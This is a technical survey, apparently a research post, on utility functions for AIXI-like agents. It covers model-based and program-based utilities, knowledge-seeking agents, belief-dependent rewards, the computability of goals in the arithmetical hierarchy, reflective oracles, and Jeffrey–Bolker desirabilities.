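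Hibbard suggests using the best model for predictions as well, which creates a different problem. If the agent keeps its present model when it considers the future, it is certain that the test will confirm A, so the test seems useless. If it infers a new model for each possible future, the probabilities it predicts can add up to more than 1. The best model has weight 0.6 before the test, 0.6 if the test confirms A and 0.4 if it confirms B. Dividing the weights after the test by the weight before it gives "probabilities" of 1 and 0.67 for the two results.

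#### Finding the best program

Hibbard gives every finite history a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores with weights that have a finite sum. The total is therefore continuous on infinite histories, even if individual scores jump. Whether the total is computable depends on the search for the best model. Even with two models, an algorithm that can only approximate their probabilities can never confirm an exact tie.

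When every deterministic program is a candidate model, the best model is the shortest program that produces the observed percepts. No algorithm can find it for every history. If one could, a short program could use it to search for and print a sequence that no program of a million bits or fewer produces. Such a sequence exists because there are more sequences than programs of that length. But the searching program would itself be far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

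An algorithm can still find the shortest program in the limit. It runs all programs shorter than its current candidate for more and more steps, and switches whenever one of them produces the history. There are finitely many shorter programs, so the switches eventually stop. The score is therefore limit computable if an algorithm can compute the utility on each program, though each switch may raise or lower it.

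For practical agents, Hibbard replaces arbitrary programs with finite stochastic models. The utility of a finite history is then computable if the model search and the matching algorithm always halt. The search may be approximate, in which case the agent's goal depends partly on which model the search returns. Hibbard later argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that definitions of AI should use only finite sets, because these are adequate for a finite universe.

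### Utility on the program that runs the world

Mennen's proposal in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* keeps every program that fits the history. The utility function U(q, a) takes a program q and a sequence of actions a. It can simulate everything that happens when the agent takes those actions in the world q describes, including events the agent never observes. The agent weights each program by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length, as AIXI does, and maximises the weighted sum of U.

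This proposal also aims to stop agents from manipulating their inputs. In an example from the online discussion of such agents, a designer wants the agent to save a princess. The agent's camera may show a rescue because the agent performed one or because it is playing a video game. Suppose a 100-bit program describes a real rescue, a 102-bit program describes the game, and both produce the same history. The shorter program has four times the weight, so if a real rescue is worth 1 and the game 0, this history is worth 0.8 on average.

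In general, the average utility of a history h with actions a is

ū(h) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) U(q, a) / Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where both sums include only programs that produce the percepts in h. This is the conditional expectation of U given the history. The denominator cancels in the calculation of expected utility, as it does for value learners, so an agent with ū chooses the same actions as Mennen's agent. Conversely, any utility function on histories defines one on programs, which gives each program the utility of the history it produces. For a fixed finite lifetime and fixed beliefs, neither approach can produce behaviour that the other can't.

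Mennen's version mainly gives designers another way to specify values. They can say how good a real rescue is and let the agent infer whether one happened. To write ū directly, they would have to infer this themselves for every possible camera record. But they must still specify in U what counts as a rescue in any program. Mennen claims that the agent is in no danger of deceiving itself. Since an agent with ū would behave identically, this protection comes from assigning the right utilities to deceptive worlds, not from the change of input alone.

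The two versions differ in computability, as values and composite utilities do for value learners. If U is non-negative and lower semicomputable, the values of computable policies over a finite lifetime are also lower semicomputable, but ū is in general only limit computable.

#### Where the equivalence breaks

The function ū depends on the agent's beliefs. If designers measure program length in a different programming language, the weights change and so does ū, but U still assigns the same utility to the same world. A designer who had written ū as a fixed function would then have to revise it.

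The equivalence also needs hypotheses that describe the world's internal events. For example, two programs may produce the same percepts while only one writes zeros in a region the agent can't see. A utility function on programs can distinguish them. But if the agent represents hypotheses only as probability assignments to percepts, as in the usual definition of a universal mixture, the two programs are the same hypothesis.

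On infinite histories, ū can be discontinuous even if U is constant on each program. Suppose U assigns 1 to a program that keeps a lamp dark forever and 0 to programs that light it. Then ū is discontinuous at the history in which the lamp stays dark, as the composite utility was in the warning-light example.

Mennen proves that a best policy exists if U is bounded and, for each program separately, changing actions far in the future makes almost no difference to U. The lamp example meets this condition, so the proof covers some agents that Wyeth and Hutter's definition of a general AIXI excludes because their utility on histories is discontinuous. When the condition fails, Mennen suggests that the agent choose a policy on the first step whose expected utility is very close to the upper bound, and follow it forever.

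#### Worlds that no program describes

A more serious objection is that the true world may not be among the programs. A world that contains AIXI, for example, can't run on an ordinary computer, because AIXI is not computable. AIXI's beliefs may still predict its percepts well, since programs that predict well gain weight. But U is then evaluated only on approximations of the true world, and an approximation can predict percepts well without being accurate about the things U measures.

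Suppose an agent cares about the temperature in a sealed room that has no effect on its sensors. Programs in its mixture that differ only in this temperature keep the same relative weights forever. The true program at least keeps some weight if it is in the mixture, but otherwise there may be no program with the right temperature. A utility function on percepts avoids this problem, but it can't refer to the room. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which a later section covers, instead defines utility in terms of which computations are running.

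Hibbard would dispute the premise for agents in the physical world, because he thinks current physics shows that finite stochastic programs can adequately model our universe. Even so, an agent may not have enough computing power to find or run the correct program.

### Agents that seek knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent that aims to explore its world completely and needs no teacher to give it rewards. Orseau proposed it partly because AIXI can settle on suboptimal behaviour. The knowledge-seeking agent values histories that its own beliefs made improbable, so its utility function depends on those beliefs.

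*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes two agents whose utilities depend on ξ(h), the probability that the universal mixture assigns to the percepts in h, given the actions. The Square agent has utility −ξ(h), and the Shannon agent has utility −log ξ(h). Their names come from their expected utilities. The Square agent's is −Σ ξ², and the Shannon agent's is −Σ ξ log ξ, which is the Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

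Suppose an agent has two hypotheses, with weights 3/4 and 1/4, and can open one of three doors. Each hypothesis predicts with certainty what is behind the first two doors, and their predictions differ only for the first. Both predict a fair coin toss behind the third.

| Door | Square utility, expected | Shannon utility, expected | Information about the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions differ | −0.625 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
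| Predictions agree | −1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Fair coin | −0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both agents prefer the first door to the second, as intended, but they like the coin best even though it teaches them nothing. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that both agents fail in general in stochastic environments. An information-seeking agent instead uses the last column, information gain, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as the drop in entropy from the agent's prior over hypotheses to its posterior. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) that this agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes.

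A delusion box lets an agent choose its own observations. A knowledge-seeking agent gains little from this because it can predict the observations it chooses, so they don't surprise it. Ring and Orseau find that the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as expected when the box is available.

#### Do these utilities fit the general definition?

Since ξ is lower semicomputable but not computable, −ξ and −log ξ are upper semicomputable but not lower semicomputable.

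Wyeth and Hutter state that their work subsumes earlier proposals for utility functions in AIXI-like agents, including these. Their definition requires a continuous, non-negative utility function. Adding 1 to −ξ makes it non-negative, but whether it is continuous depends on how the agent treats the future.

| Utility | Bounded | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| −ξ or −log ξ after a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |
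| Sum of −log ξ for each new percept, with weight 2⁻ᵗ on day t | Yes | Yes |
| Limit of −ξ over an infinite history | Yes | No |
| Limit of −log ξ over an infinite history | No | No |

With a fixed horizon, surprise is bounded because there are finitely many histories to score and ξ is positive on all of them. The discounted sum is also bounded. A program can produce any t percepts by listing them, so the total surprise after t days grows at most roughly in proportion to t, and the weights 2⁻ᵗ shrink much faster than that.

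Without a horizon or a discount, the utilities don't meet the definition. If the lamp stays dark forever, ξ stays above some positive number, because the program "always dark" keeps its weight. Other histories start with n dark days and then continue so irregularly that ξ falls to 0. However large n is, their utility −ξ approaches 0, while the dark history's utility stays below 0 by a fixed amount.

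Even the expectation of −log ξ is infinite. Under one hypothesis in the mixture, every percept includes a fair coin flip, so the expected surprise after n days is at least n bits. Because this hypothesis has positive weight, the expected utility grows without limit under every policy.

De Blanc's theorem about unbounded utilities requires an algorithm that can confirm arbitrarily large utilities. No algorithm can do that for −log ξ, so the theorem does not give this result. If an algorithm could find a history with a confirmed surprise of more than N bits, a program containing the algorithm and the number N could produce that history. The history's surprise would then be at most about 2 log₂ N bits plus a constant, which is less than N when N is large.

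Wyeth and Hutter's claim is therefore correct for knowledge seekers with a fixed horizon, for which their definition guarantees a best policy. Theorem 16, their result on approximating values from below, still doesn't apply, because it requires a lower semicomputable utility function. Leike and Hutter fill part of this gap. For finite lifetimes, they show that the optimal values of entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are limit computable, as are policies within any given margin of the best. Their bound for exactly optimal policies is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, and they expect that it can't be improved.

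#### Missing probability and exploration

Leike and Hutter use normalised probabilities because missing probability can be mistaken for knowledge. In their example, two hypotheses are equally likely, and only action α distinguishes them. After α, one predicts a 0 with probability 0.1 and the other predicts a 1 with probability 0.1. After action β, both predict a 0 with probability 0.5. In every case, the environment ends with the remaining probability.

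Without normalisation, α is worth −2 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.432, and β is worth −0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent chooses β, even though it learns nothing from it. With normalisation, α is worth 1 bit because it gives a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and β is worth 0 bits because it always gives a 0.

A knowledge-seeking component can also help an agent that wants rewards. Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores for a while whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, and otherwise pursues rewards. Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable version for suitable discount functions. In every computable environment, the average gap between this version's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero.

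### Rewards that depend on beliefs

Planning researchers use a more restricted version of the same idea. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent knows the possible states and their probabilities but can't see the current state. The agent keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to each state, and updates it by Bayes' rule. An ordinary reward r(s, a) depends only on the state and the action, so its expectation Σₛ b(s) r(s, a) is linear in the belief.

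In a ρ-POMDP, the reward may be any function of the belief. This lets designers reward a robot for knowing where it is. *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) combines an expected state reward with a weighted information term, which may depend on two successive beliefs and the action and observation between them.

The shape of the reward determines whether an agent benefits from information. Suppose a machine works with probability p = 0.6, and a test would show for certain whether it does.

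| Reward at belief p | Without the test | Expected reward after the test |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The larger of p and 1 − p | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 if p is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The first reward is linear, so the test alone makes no difference. The second is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between any two of its points, so by Jensen's inequality free information can't lower its expectation. The third is neither linear nor convex, and it penalises the test for the same reason that choosing a single best model does.

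Convexity also helps with planning. With ordinary rewards, the value of a fixed plan for responding to observations is linear in the starting belief. Over a finite horizon there are finitely many such plans, and the optimal value at each belief is the highest of their values, so the optimal value function is piecewise linear and convex. Smallwood and Sondik proved in 1973 that each step of the standard planning algorithm preserves this shape. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) explains that the algorithm can then compute and store the value function as a finite set of linear functions. Over an infinite horizon, the value function is still convex but may not be piecewise linear. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that piecewise linear functions can approximate it as closely as desired.

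If a belief-dependent reward is convex, the optimal value is convex too, because averaging over the possible next observations and taking the best of several actions both preserve convexity. A curved reward such as negative entropy makes the value curved as well, but a planner can approximate the reward from below by the maximum of finitely many tangents and then use the methods for piecewise linear functions.

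Convexity can reduce the number of beliefs a planner has to consider. *Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement* (2019) uses convexity to bound the value of a team's plan from below. By Jensen's inequality, the average value over many histories is at least the value at their average belief. The bound is exact for ordinary rewards, and it still holds when some steps use ordinary rewards and others use convex ones. *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses the convexity of the optimal value to guide deep reinforcement learning.

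A convex reward can still be discontinuous. For example, a reward of 1 for complete certainty (p = 0 or p = 1) and 0 for any other belief, even p = 0.999999, is convex. But it is not computable from p, because it jumps when p reaches 0 or 1.

The discounted sum of belief-dependent rewards is a computable utility function if there are finitely many states, the probabilities are computable, the rewards are bounded and computable, and the agent never has to update on an observation of probability zero. An agent with AIXI's beliefs has infinitely many programs instead of states and can only approximate their posterior weights in the limit, so a reward that depends on those weights is generally not computable from the history, even if it is convex and continuous in them.

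## Admitting less computable utility functions

Some of the utility functions in the previous sections are only limit computable, and the goal of lighting a lamp on infinitely many days isn't even limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter end their paper with a plan to study utility functions "with hypercomputability levels higher in the arithmetic hierarchy". They had focused on events at finite times because tail events, which depend on the unlimited future, often have no best policy.

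### Counting quantifiers

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks statements by their quantifiers, the phrases "there exists" and "for all" that precede a condition a program can check. *The arithmetic hierarchy* (Hadzilacos, 2025) describes it as a classification by "degree of uncomputability". A statement with n alternating quantifiers is Σₙ if it starts with "there exists" and Πₙ if it starts with "for all". A statement that can be written both ways is Δₙ.

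Only alternations between "there exists" and "for all" raise a statement's level in the hierarchy. As Arbital's *Arithmetical hierarchy* explains, a single number such as 2ˣ · 3ʸ can encode a pair (x, y), so "there exist x and y" is no harder than "there exists z". Each of the following utility functions is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise.

| Utility function | Statement | Level |
|---|---|---|
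| *Ever* | There is a day on which the lamp lights | Σ₁ |
| *Never* | On all days, the lamp stays dark | Π₁ |
| *Eventually always* | There is a day after which the lamp lights on all days | Σ₂ |
| *Infinitely often* | For every day, there is a later day on which the lamp lights | Π₂ |
| *One third* | For every margin, there is a day after which the share of lit days so far is always within the margin of 1/3 | Π₃ |

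The goal of exactly one registered push is Δ₂ because one can write it both as "there is a day with a push, and all other days have none" and as "for every two days, at most one has a push, and there is a day with one". For yes-or-no goals, Δ₂ is the same as limit computable.

One third cannot be reworded to use only two quantifiers. *Normal numbers and subsets of N with given densities* (1994) proves that having any given exact long-run frequency is a Π₃-complete property, which means that every other Π₃ property can be translated into it.

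### From events to numbers

Utility functions with many values can be classified by how hard it is to confirm that the utility exceeds a given number. *Effective recurrence for computable measure-preserving transformations* (2026) calls a function f n-lower-semicomputable if "f(h) > q" is a Σₙ statement for every rational number q, with a single method that works for all q. A function is n-upper-semicomputable if the same is true of "f(h) < q", and n-computable if it is both. When n = 1, these are the ordinary notions of lower semicomputable, upper semicomputable and computable. A 2-computable function is limit computable.

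The definition agrees with the table. "Eventually always" exceeds 1/2 exactly when its Σ₂ statement is true, so it is 2-lower-semicomputable. "Infinitely often" is below 1/2 exactly when its Π₂ statement is false, so it is 2-upper-semicomputable.

The long-run share of lit days is an example with more than two values. Let sₙ be the share after n days. It may never settle: if lit and dark runs alternate and each run is twice as long as the last, the share keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. A designer can use the upper end of this range,

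L = inf_N sup_{n ≥ N} sₙ,

which is 2/3 here. *Computable Ergodic Optimisation* (2026) ranks single real numbers by the same kind of alternation between suprema and infima. A supremum plays the role of "there exists", because a supremum exceeds q exactly when some member of the sequence does. L begins with an infimum and alternates once, so it is 2-upper-semicomputable. Long-run averages are a standard objective in reinforcement learning when the designer doesn't want to discount, so utility functions at level 2 are already in use.

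Wyeth's post *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions* (2026) announces an introduction to this subject, written with Hutter and meant for use in algorithmic information theory. When a reader asked what it was for, Wyeth replied that the predictions of Solomonoff induction are real numbers, and that calculating a value from them takes further operations such as sums and products. If we know the level of each part in the hierarchy, we can bound the level of the result. Wyeth conceded that these operations usually sit lower in the hierarchy than the predictions, so a full theory is in some sense more than the task needs. For functions that take real numbers as input, the theory also assumes extensionality, which normally means that the output depends on the number itself and not on how the input represents it. Wyeth isn't sure this assumption is necessary. The post doesn't mention utility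 functions.

### What ordinary rewards already cost

An agent with discounted rewards has a continuous utility function, yet its best policy can be well above the computable level. Leike and Hutter prove the following upper bounds for an infinite horizon.

| Agent | Nearly best policy | Exactly best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | Δ₁ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, if rewards before a history breaks off count | Δ₂ | Δ₃ |
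| AIXI as originally defined | Δ₃ | Δ₄ |

Exact optimality requires one extra level because actions can tie. If an algorithm can compute the values of actions A and B, "B is better" is a Σ₁ statement, so the agent can guess A and switch to B if it confirms that B is better.

The original definition of AIXI is harder to compute because it counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. For each number of days m, an algorithm can approximate from below the probability that a history lasts m more days. These probabilities fall as m grows, so the probability that it lasts forever is an infimum of suprema, which is a level-2 number. Finding it to a given precision can require a Δ₃ procedure.

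Leike and Hutter require an ideal agent to be limit computable, and only the entries at Δ₁ and Δ₂ guarantee this. They also prove lower bounds that match their upper bounds in most cases, so better algorithms would not lower most of these levels.

### What goals at level 2 cost

The value of a fixed policy stays at the level of the utility function if the agent's beliefs are computable. For Infinitely often, it is

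V = inf_N sup_{n ≥ N} P(the lamp lights on some day from N to n).

Suppose the lamp lights on day t with probability 1/t, independently of other days. The chance that it lights between days N and n is 1 − (N − 1)/n, which approaches 1 as n grows. This is true for every N, so the value is 1. If the daily probability is 1/t² instead, the chance that it lights on or after day N is 1/N, which approaches 0 as N grows, so the value is 0. No finite stretch of days determines the value, because V contains one limit inside another. If the beliefs themselves are only limit computable, the value may be a level higher.

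Choosing a policy can be much harder than evaluating one. Long-established results in computability theory about endless sequences of choices have the following consequences for an agent that knows its environment. The application to utility functions is derived from those results and is not a published theorem.

| Goal | Some nearly best policy is |
|---|---|
| Ever | Computable |
| Never | Limit computable, though sometimes none is computable |
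| Eventually always | Limit computable |
| Infinitely often | Sometimes at no level of the hierarchy |

For the goal Ever, a finite table of actions comes within any margin of the highest achievable value. For Never, the agent has finitely many actions each day, and an algorithm can approximate from above the chance of staying safe after each one. If the errors are small enough each day, the total loss stays within the margin. Eventually always adds only one unknown, the day N from which the lamp should stay lit. Once a designer fixes a good N, the agent has a goal like Never. There may be no algorithm that can find a good N, but a limit-computable policy with that N built in exists.

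For Infinitely often, suppose the agent writes a list of whole numbers. To write n, it rests n times and then pushes a button, so "rest, rest, push, push" writes 2 and 0. After each push, a program checks whether the list is still allowed. If it is, the lamp lights for a day, and otherwise the lamp stays dark forever. To light the lamp infinitely often, the agent must keep adding numbers forever while the list stays allowed.

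For some checking programs, some allowed lists are endless, but none of these is in the arithmetical hierarchy. An agent in such an environment could achieve a utility of 1, but every policy in the hierarchy has value 0, even if it randomises. The argument that works for Never fails here because the agent can choose from infinitely many numbers before each light. Limiting the length of a rest would make the choices finite.

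A limiting share of 1/3 poses the same difficulty. The environment can make the share of lit days swing around 1/3 and shrink the swings each time the agent correctly extends the list. The share then converges to 1/3 only if the agent succeeds infinitely often.

These examples need an environment with unlimited memory. If a known environment has finitely many states and exact fractional probabilities, standard algorithms from program verification can compute the highest chance of lighting the lamp infinitely often. But a small change in the probabilities can greatly change the result. A machine that lights the lamp half the time has value 1 if it never breaks, but value 0 if it has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking for good each day. An agent that must learn this probability from experience can't rely on such an algorithm.

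### Averaging within a level

Averaging preserves computability better than searching for policies does. *Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem* (2026) describes Δ₁ as containing the computable numbers and Δ₂ as containing those that an algorithm can approximate in the limit. The numbers at each level Δₙ are closed under addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by nonzero numbers, so if finitely many candidate utility functions and their weights are n-computable, their average is too. Letting the evidence accumulate forever can raise the level by one, because the limit of n-computable functions, where it exists, is in general only (n + 1)-computable.

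The mixture of all computable distributions in Wyeth's *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* is limit computable, one level above its components. Wyeth notes that no limit-computable predictor can do nearly as well as all other limit-computable predictors, so the limit-computable level doesn't contain a mixture of all its members either. The argument that ruled out a computable mixture of all computable distributions also applies at this level, and any mixture of a whole level formed this way is above that level.

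If an agent's candidates are all the utility functions at some level of computability, and their weights come from a mixture over that level, the composite utility function can fall outside it. This is a problem for an agent that wants to consider every goal of its own kind.

### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions a program can't settle. An oracle for the halting problem answers questions about ordinary programs, but not about programs that use the oracle. Those questions need a stronger oracle, which has the same limit. A reflective oracle avoids this hierarchy because it answers questions about the machines that consult it.

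These machines can toss coins and ask the oracle questions. On a given input, each outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. A question names a machine M, an input x and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. The oracle must follow two rules:

- If P(M(x) = 1) > p, it answers yes.
- If P(M(x) = 0) > 1 − p, it answers no.

In all other cases it may answer at random.

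Without randomness, the oracle would face a paradox. Let D be a machine that queries the oracle on whether D itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.3, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, D never outputs 1, and if it always answers no, D always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 0.7, D outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3. A random answer is allowed in this case because the probability is neither above nor below 0.3.

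Many machines may query the oracle about each other at once, so its answer probabilities must work for all of them. Fixed-point theorems guarantee that such probabilities exist, much as they guarantee that every finite game has an equilibrium in randomised strategies.

#### A mixture inside its own class

The oracle also makes it possible to replace a machine that might run forever with one that produces an output. The replacement queries the oracle on whether the original outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on, until it has determined the probability as precisely as it needs. It then outputs 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. The replacement has the same output probabilities as the original if the original always halts. If the original runs forever, the oracle's answers still lead the replacement to output a 0 or a 1.

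An algorithm can list all the machines and repair each one, producing a list of predictors that never stop predicting. Such a list is impossible with ordinary programs. Each predictor gives an ordinary probability distribution, so there is no missing probability to interpret.

A weighted mixture of the whole list, including a fair coin, gives every finite record a nonzero probability. To predict the next symbol, a machine uses the oracle to find the probability each predictor assigned to the record so far, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and averages the predictions with those weights. Since this procedure is itself a machine that uses the oracle, the mixture belongs to the same class as the predictors it combines, and it stays in that class after a Bayesian update on any finite record.

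The earlier proof against such mixtures built a sequence by always choosing the symbol with the lower probability under the mixture. A machine with the oracle can try the same construction, but when the mixture's probability is near the threshold, the oracle answers at random, so the symbols are random too. The mixture can predict such a sequence with probabilities near one half, and no other predictor in the class does much better.

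An agent can also find an exactly best action if values lie between 0 and 1. To compare actions A and B, it constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + (V(A) − V(B))/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If the values are 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55 and the oracle must answer yes. If the values are equal, any answer is acceptable because the actions are equally good, so the agent no longer needs an extra level to handle ties.

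#### The limit-computable version

In August 2025, Wyeth announced a paper on reflective oracles and the "grain of truth" problem, written with Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor. In that problem, several Bayesian agents play a game, and each must give positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. Those policies depend on the other agents' beliefs, so the class of policies has to contain the best responses to mixtures of its own policies. The paper's construction uses a limit-computable oracle.

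An oracle at that level exists because an algorithm can converge on its answers. The algorithm simulates the machines, and if proposed answers break a rule, it finds the violation in finite time. It divides the possible answers into smaller and smaller regions, discards any region in which it finds violations everywhere, and always guesses the first remaining one. At each degree of fineness, the guesses eventually settle because there are finitely many regions and a discarded region never returns. Agents that use this oracle are limit computable, so they meet Leike and Hutter's standard.

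### A closed class of utility functions

The paper concerns agents that predict each other's behaviour. The step to learned utility functions is an inference from the same construction.

Suppose each candidate utility function is a repaired machine that reads a finite history, and the history's utility is the probability that the machine outputs 1. A composite utility is then another such machine, which samples a candidate from the posterior and runs it. If two candidates have posterior probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and give a history utilities of 0.5 and 1, the composite outputs 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The candidates can be all the machines in the class, even if some are themselves averages over the class. This construction also covers some utilities that depend on beliefs, such as 1 − ξ(h), where ξ is now the reflective mixture.

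The candidate utility functions must share a bound, because their values are represented as probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Functions with jumps can't be represented exactly. For example, suppose a history should have utility 1 when the agent's probability for some model is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. When that probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, which gives the history a utility between 0 and 1 that the designer didn't choose.

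Closure also holds only for finite histories, though discounted daily scores extend it to infinite ones and give a continuous utility. The limiting weights on an infinite history may still not exist, as with the stream of evidence bits, and no machine that reads finite records can express Infinitely often. The class is closed but still excludes the higher goals that Wyeth and Hutter want to study.

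Many different oracles satisfy the rules. They allow any answers about a machine that always runs forever, so the utility that its repaired version assigns depends on which oracle the agent uses. Two agents with the same candidates, weights and evidence could have different composite utilities if they used different oracles. Designers could exclude candidates that run forever, but no algorithm can identify all of them.

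## Values that are not one real number per history

The utility functions in the previous sections assign one real number to each history, or to each program that could produce it. Some researchers want to change the input. Demski proposes valuing events instead of complete histories, and Kosoy proposes valuing the computations that the universe runs. Others want to change the output to a ranked list of numbers or to several numbers that may conflict.

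### Values on events

In the 1960s, Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a version of expected utility theory that starts from events, such as "it rains tomorrow". Each event has a probability P and a desirability D, which measures how good it would be to learn that the event is true. The two are connected by an averaging rule. If A and B can't both happen, then

D(A or B) = [P(A) D(A) + P(B) D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

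Suppose somebody is planning a picnic.

| Tomorrow's weather | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.5 | 10 |
| Cloud | 0.3 | 5 |
| Rain | 0.2 | −10 |

The desirability of "cloud or rain" is (0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10)) / 0.5 = −1. Averaging this with sun gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5, the same as averaging all three events at once. We can also divide the events further. If "cloud with wind" has probability 0.1 and desirability 3, and "cloud without wind" has probability 0.2 and desirability 6, their probability-weighted average is 5, which is the desirability of "cloud".

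A history's expected utility given an event also follows the averaging rule, so ordinary expected utility theory fits this framework. But the framework doesn't need a utility function on histories. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* points out that the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assume every event can be divided further, so no event describes a complete world.

Preferences between events do not fully determine an agent's probabilities. Probabilities of 0.555, 0.303 and 0.142 for sun, cloud and rain, with desirabilities of about 9.0, 5.0 and −14.1, rank every combination of these events in the same order as the numbers in the table do. An observer who knew only the picnic planner's preferences could not tell which set of numbers the planner uses.

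### The case for events

Demski argues against "reductive utility", the view that an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe and that a computable utility function gives each configuration a number. Under reductive utility, an agent that cares about beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of particles. In the event framework, "there is a beautiful painting in this room" can have its own desirability. The agent infers both paintings and particles from experience, and neither has to be defined in terms of the other.

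The framework also allows some preferences that no computable function on histories can represent. One example is Demski's button, where a press on any day is worth 10 and never pressing is worth −10. An agent can still compute the desirabilities it needs if its beliefs are simple enough, for example if it initially gives probability 1/4 to never pressing the button and (3/4) × 2⁻ᵗ to first pressing it on day t.

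| Days without a press | Probability of a press later | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −4.5 |
| 10 | 0.003 | −9.9 |

Pressing the button today is always worth 10, so the agent presses it immediately. The agent can assign −10 to "I never press the button" because it only has to consider this event, not recognise it from a finite record.

More broadly, Demski wants to avoid excluding preferences that people might have. People describe what they value in several vocabularies that don't translate neatly into each other. Demski's example is somebody who wants to reconcile the values of classical economics with those of a hippie. The two outlooks largely concern different things, so the person can't simply average two utility functions and has to work out how the values fit together. Demski sees no reason to assume that this reflection ever finishes and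 produces a utility function on one fixed set of entities. An agent that learns human values might therefore have a reasonable judgement about each event it considers, and keep revising these judgements, without ever arriving at a utility function.

Kosoy replied that this is a fact about humans, whose preferences are only partly coherent. A theory of ideal agents doesn't have to explain how to reconcile economists with hippies. An AI could model people's preferences as changing over time, and learn from evidence how they change.

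Demski prefers a version of the framework that uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them so that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit them. Utility is then a quantity the agent keeps estimating. Demski concedes that such an agent could procrastinate forever if waiting had some real benefit. Each day it could believe that it will press the button eventually, and this belief is coherent even if false.

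In a review of the essay, Kosoy calls the case for the Jeffrey–Bolker framework weak. A complete proposal would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how observations change their desirabilities, and prove something about how well the resulting agent behaves. Kosoy thinks that Demski expects logical induction to supply all this, but that Demski has not shown that it does.

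### A button controlled by a random program

Kosoy's review also gives an example in which the desirabilities are not computable. Suppose somebody writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A machine then runs the program and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. The probability of any finite record is computable. One can find the chance of no press in the first n days by running the program from every sequence of n coin tosses for n steps, since a program can't read more than n bits in that time.

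The chance that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. This number is known as Chaitin's constant, Ω, and no algorithm can compute it to arbitrary precision. With utilities of 10 and −10, the desirability of the whole situation is 20Ω − 10, which is not computable either. Waiting doesn't help. If Ωₙ is the chance of a press in the first n days, the chance of a later press after n days without one is

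(Ω − Ωₙ) / (1 − Ωₙ).

Since Ωₙ is computable, anyone who could compute this fraction could also compute Ω.

Demski's example avoids this problem because its probabilities follow a simple formula. Kosoy doubts that the example is typical and asks how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the conditional expectations an agent needs are computable.

However, an algorithm can approximate Ω from below by running all programs for longer and longer and adding up the probabilities of those that have halted. Once programs with a total probability of 0.3 have halted, Ω must be at least 0.3. The desirability 20Ω − 10 is therefore lower semicomputable. This meets the weaker standard of admissibility, under which an algorithm only has to approximate values. Kosoy's example shows that moving from histories to events doesn't make the agent's evaluations computable in general, but it doesn't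 rule out an agent using such a utility function.

The difference can affect decisions, such as when the agent can either accept a certain utility of 0 or let the random program run. Running the program is better if Ω is above 1/2, in which case the rising estimates will eventually rise above 1/2 too. If Ω is below 1/2, the estimates stay below 1/2 forever, and the agent can't tell from them whether they will cross it later. Requiring coherent beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because some programs never halt but can't be proved never to halt. Demski acknowledges that logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about such questions.

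### Optimal policies and bounded loss

In a discussion of the essay, Kosoy also objected that a discontinuous utility function may have no optimal policy, as in the earlier example of an agent that always gains by waiting another day. Kosoy finds these functions strange and poorly motivated. The review adds that generalising is often less useful than first understanding the simplest interesting case, and that researchers don't yet understand agents with computable utility functions well enough.

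Demski replied that an agent without an optimal policy can aim for bounded loss. The agent would never be perfect, but the loss from its mistakes would be limited. Demski said that this is harder for utilities than for beliefs, and that the idea was an untested intuition.

If utilities are bounded, some policy meets this goal for any given margin. But an agent that reapplies the margin each morning may never press the button, as in the earlier waiting example. Demski suggests that human judgement could help. If a person watching the agent would shout at it to press the button now, the agent is failing by that person's standards, and its method of learning values should account for that.

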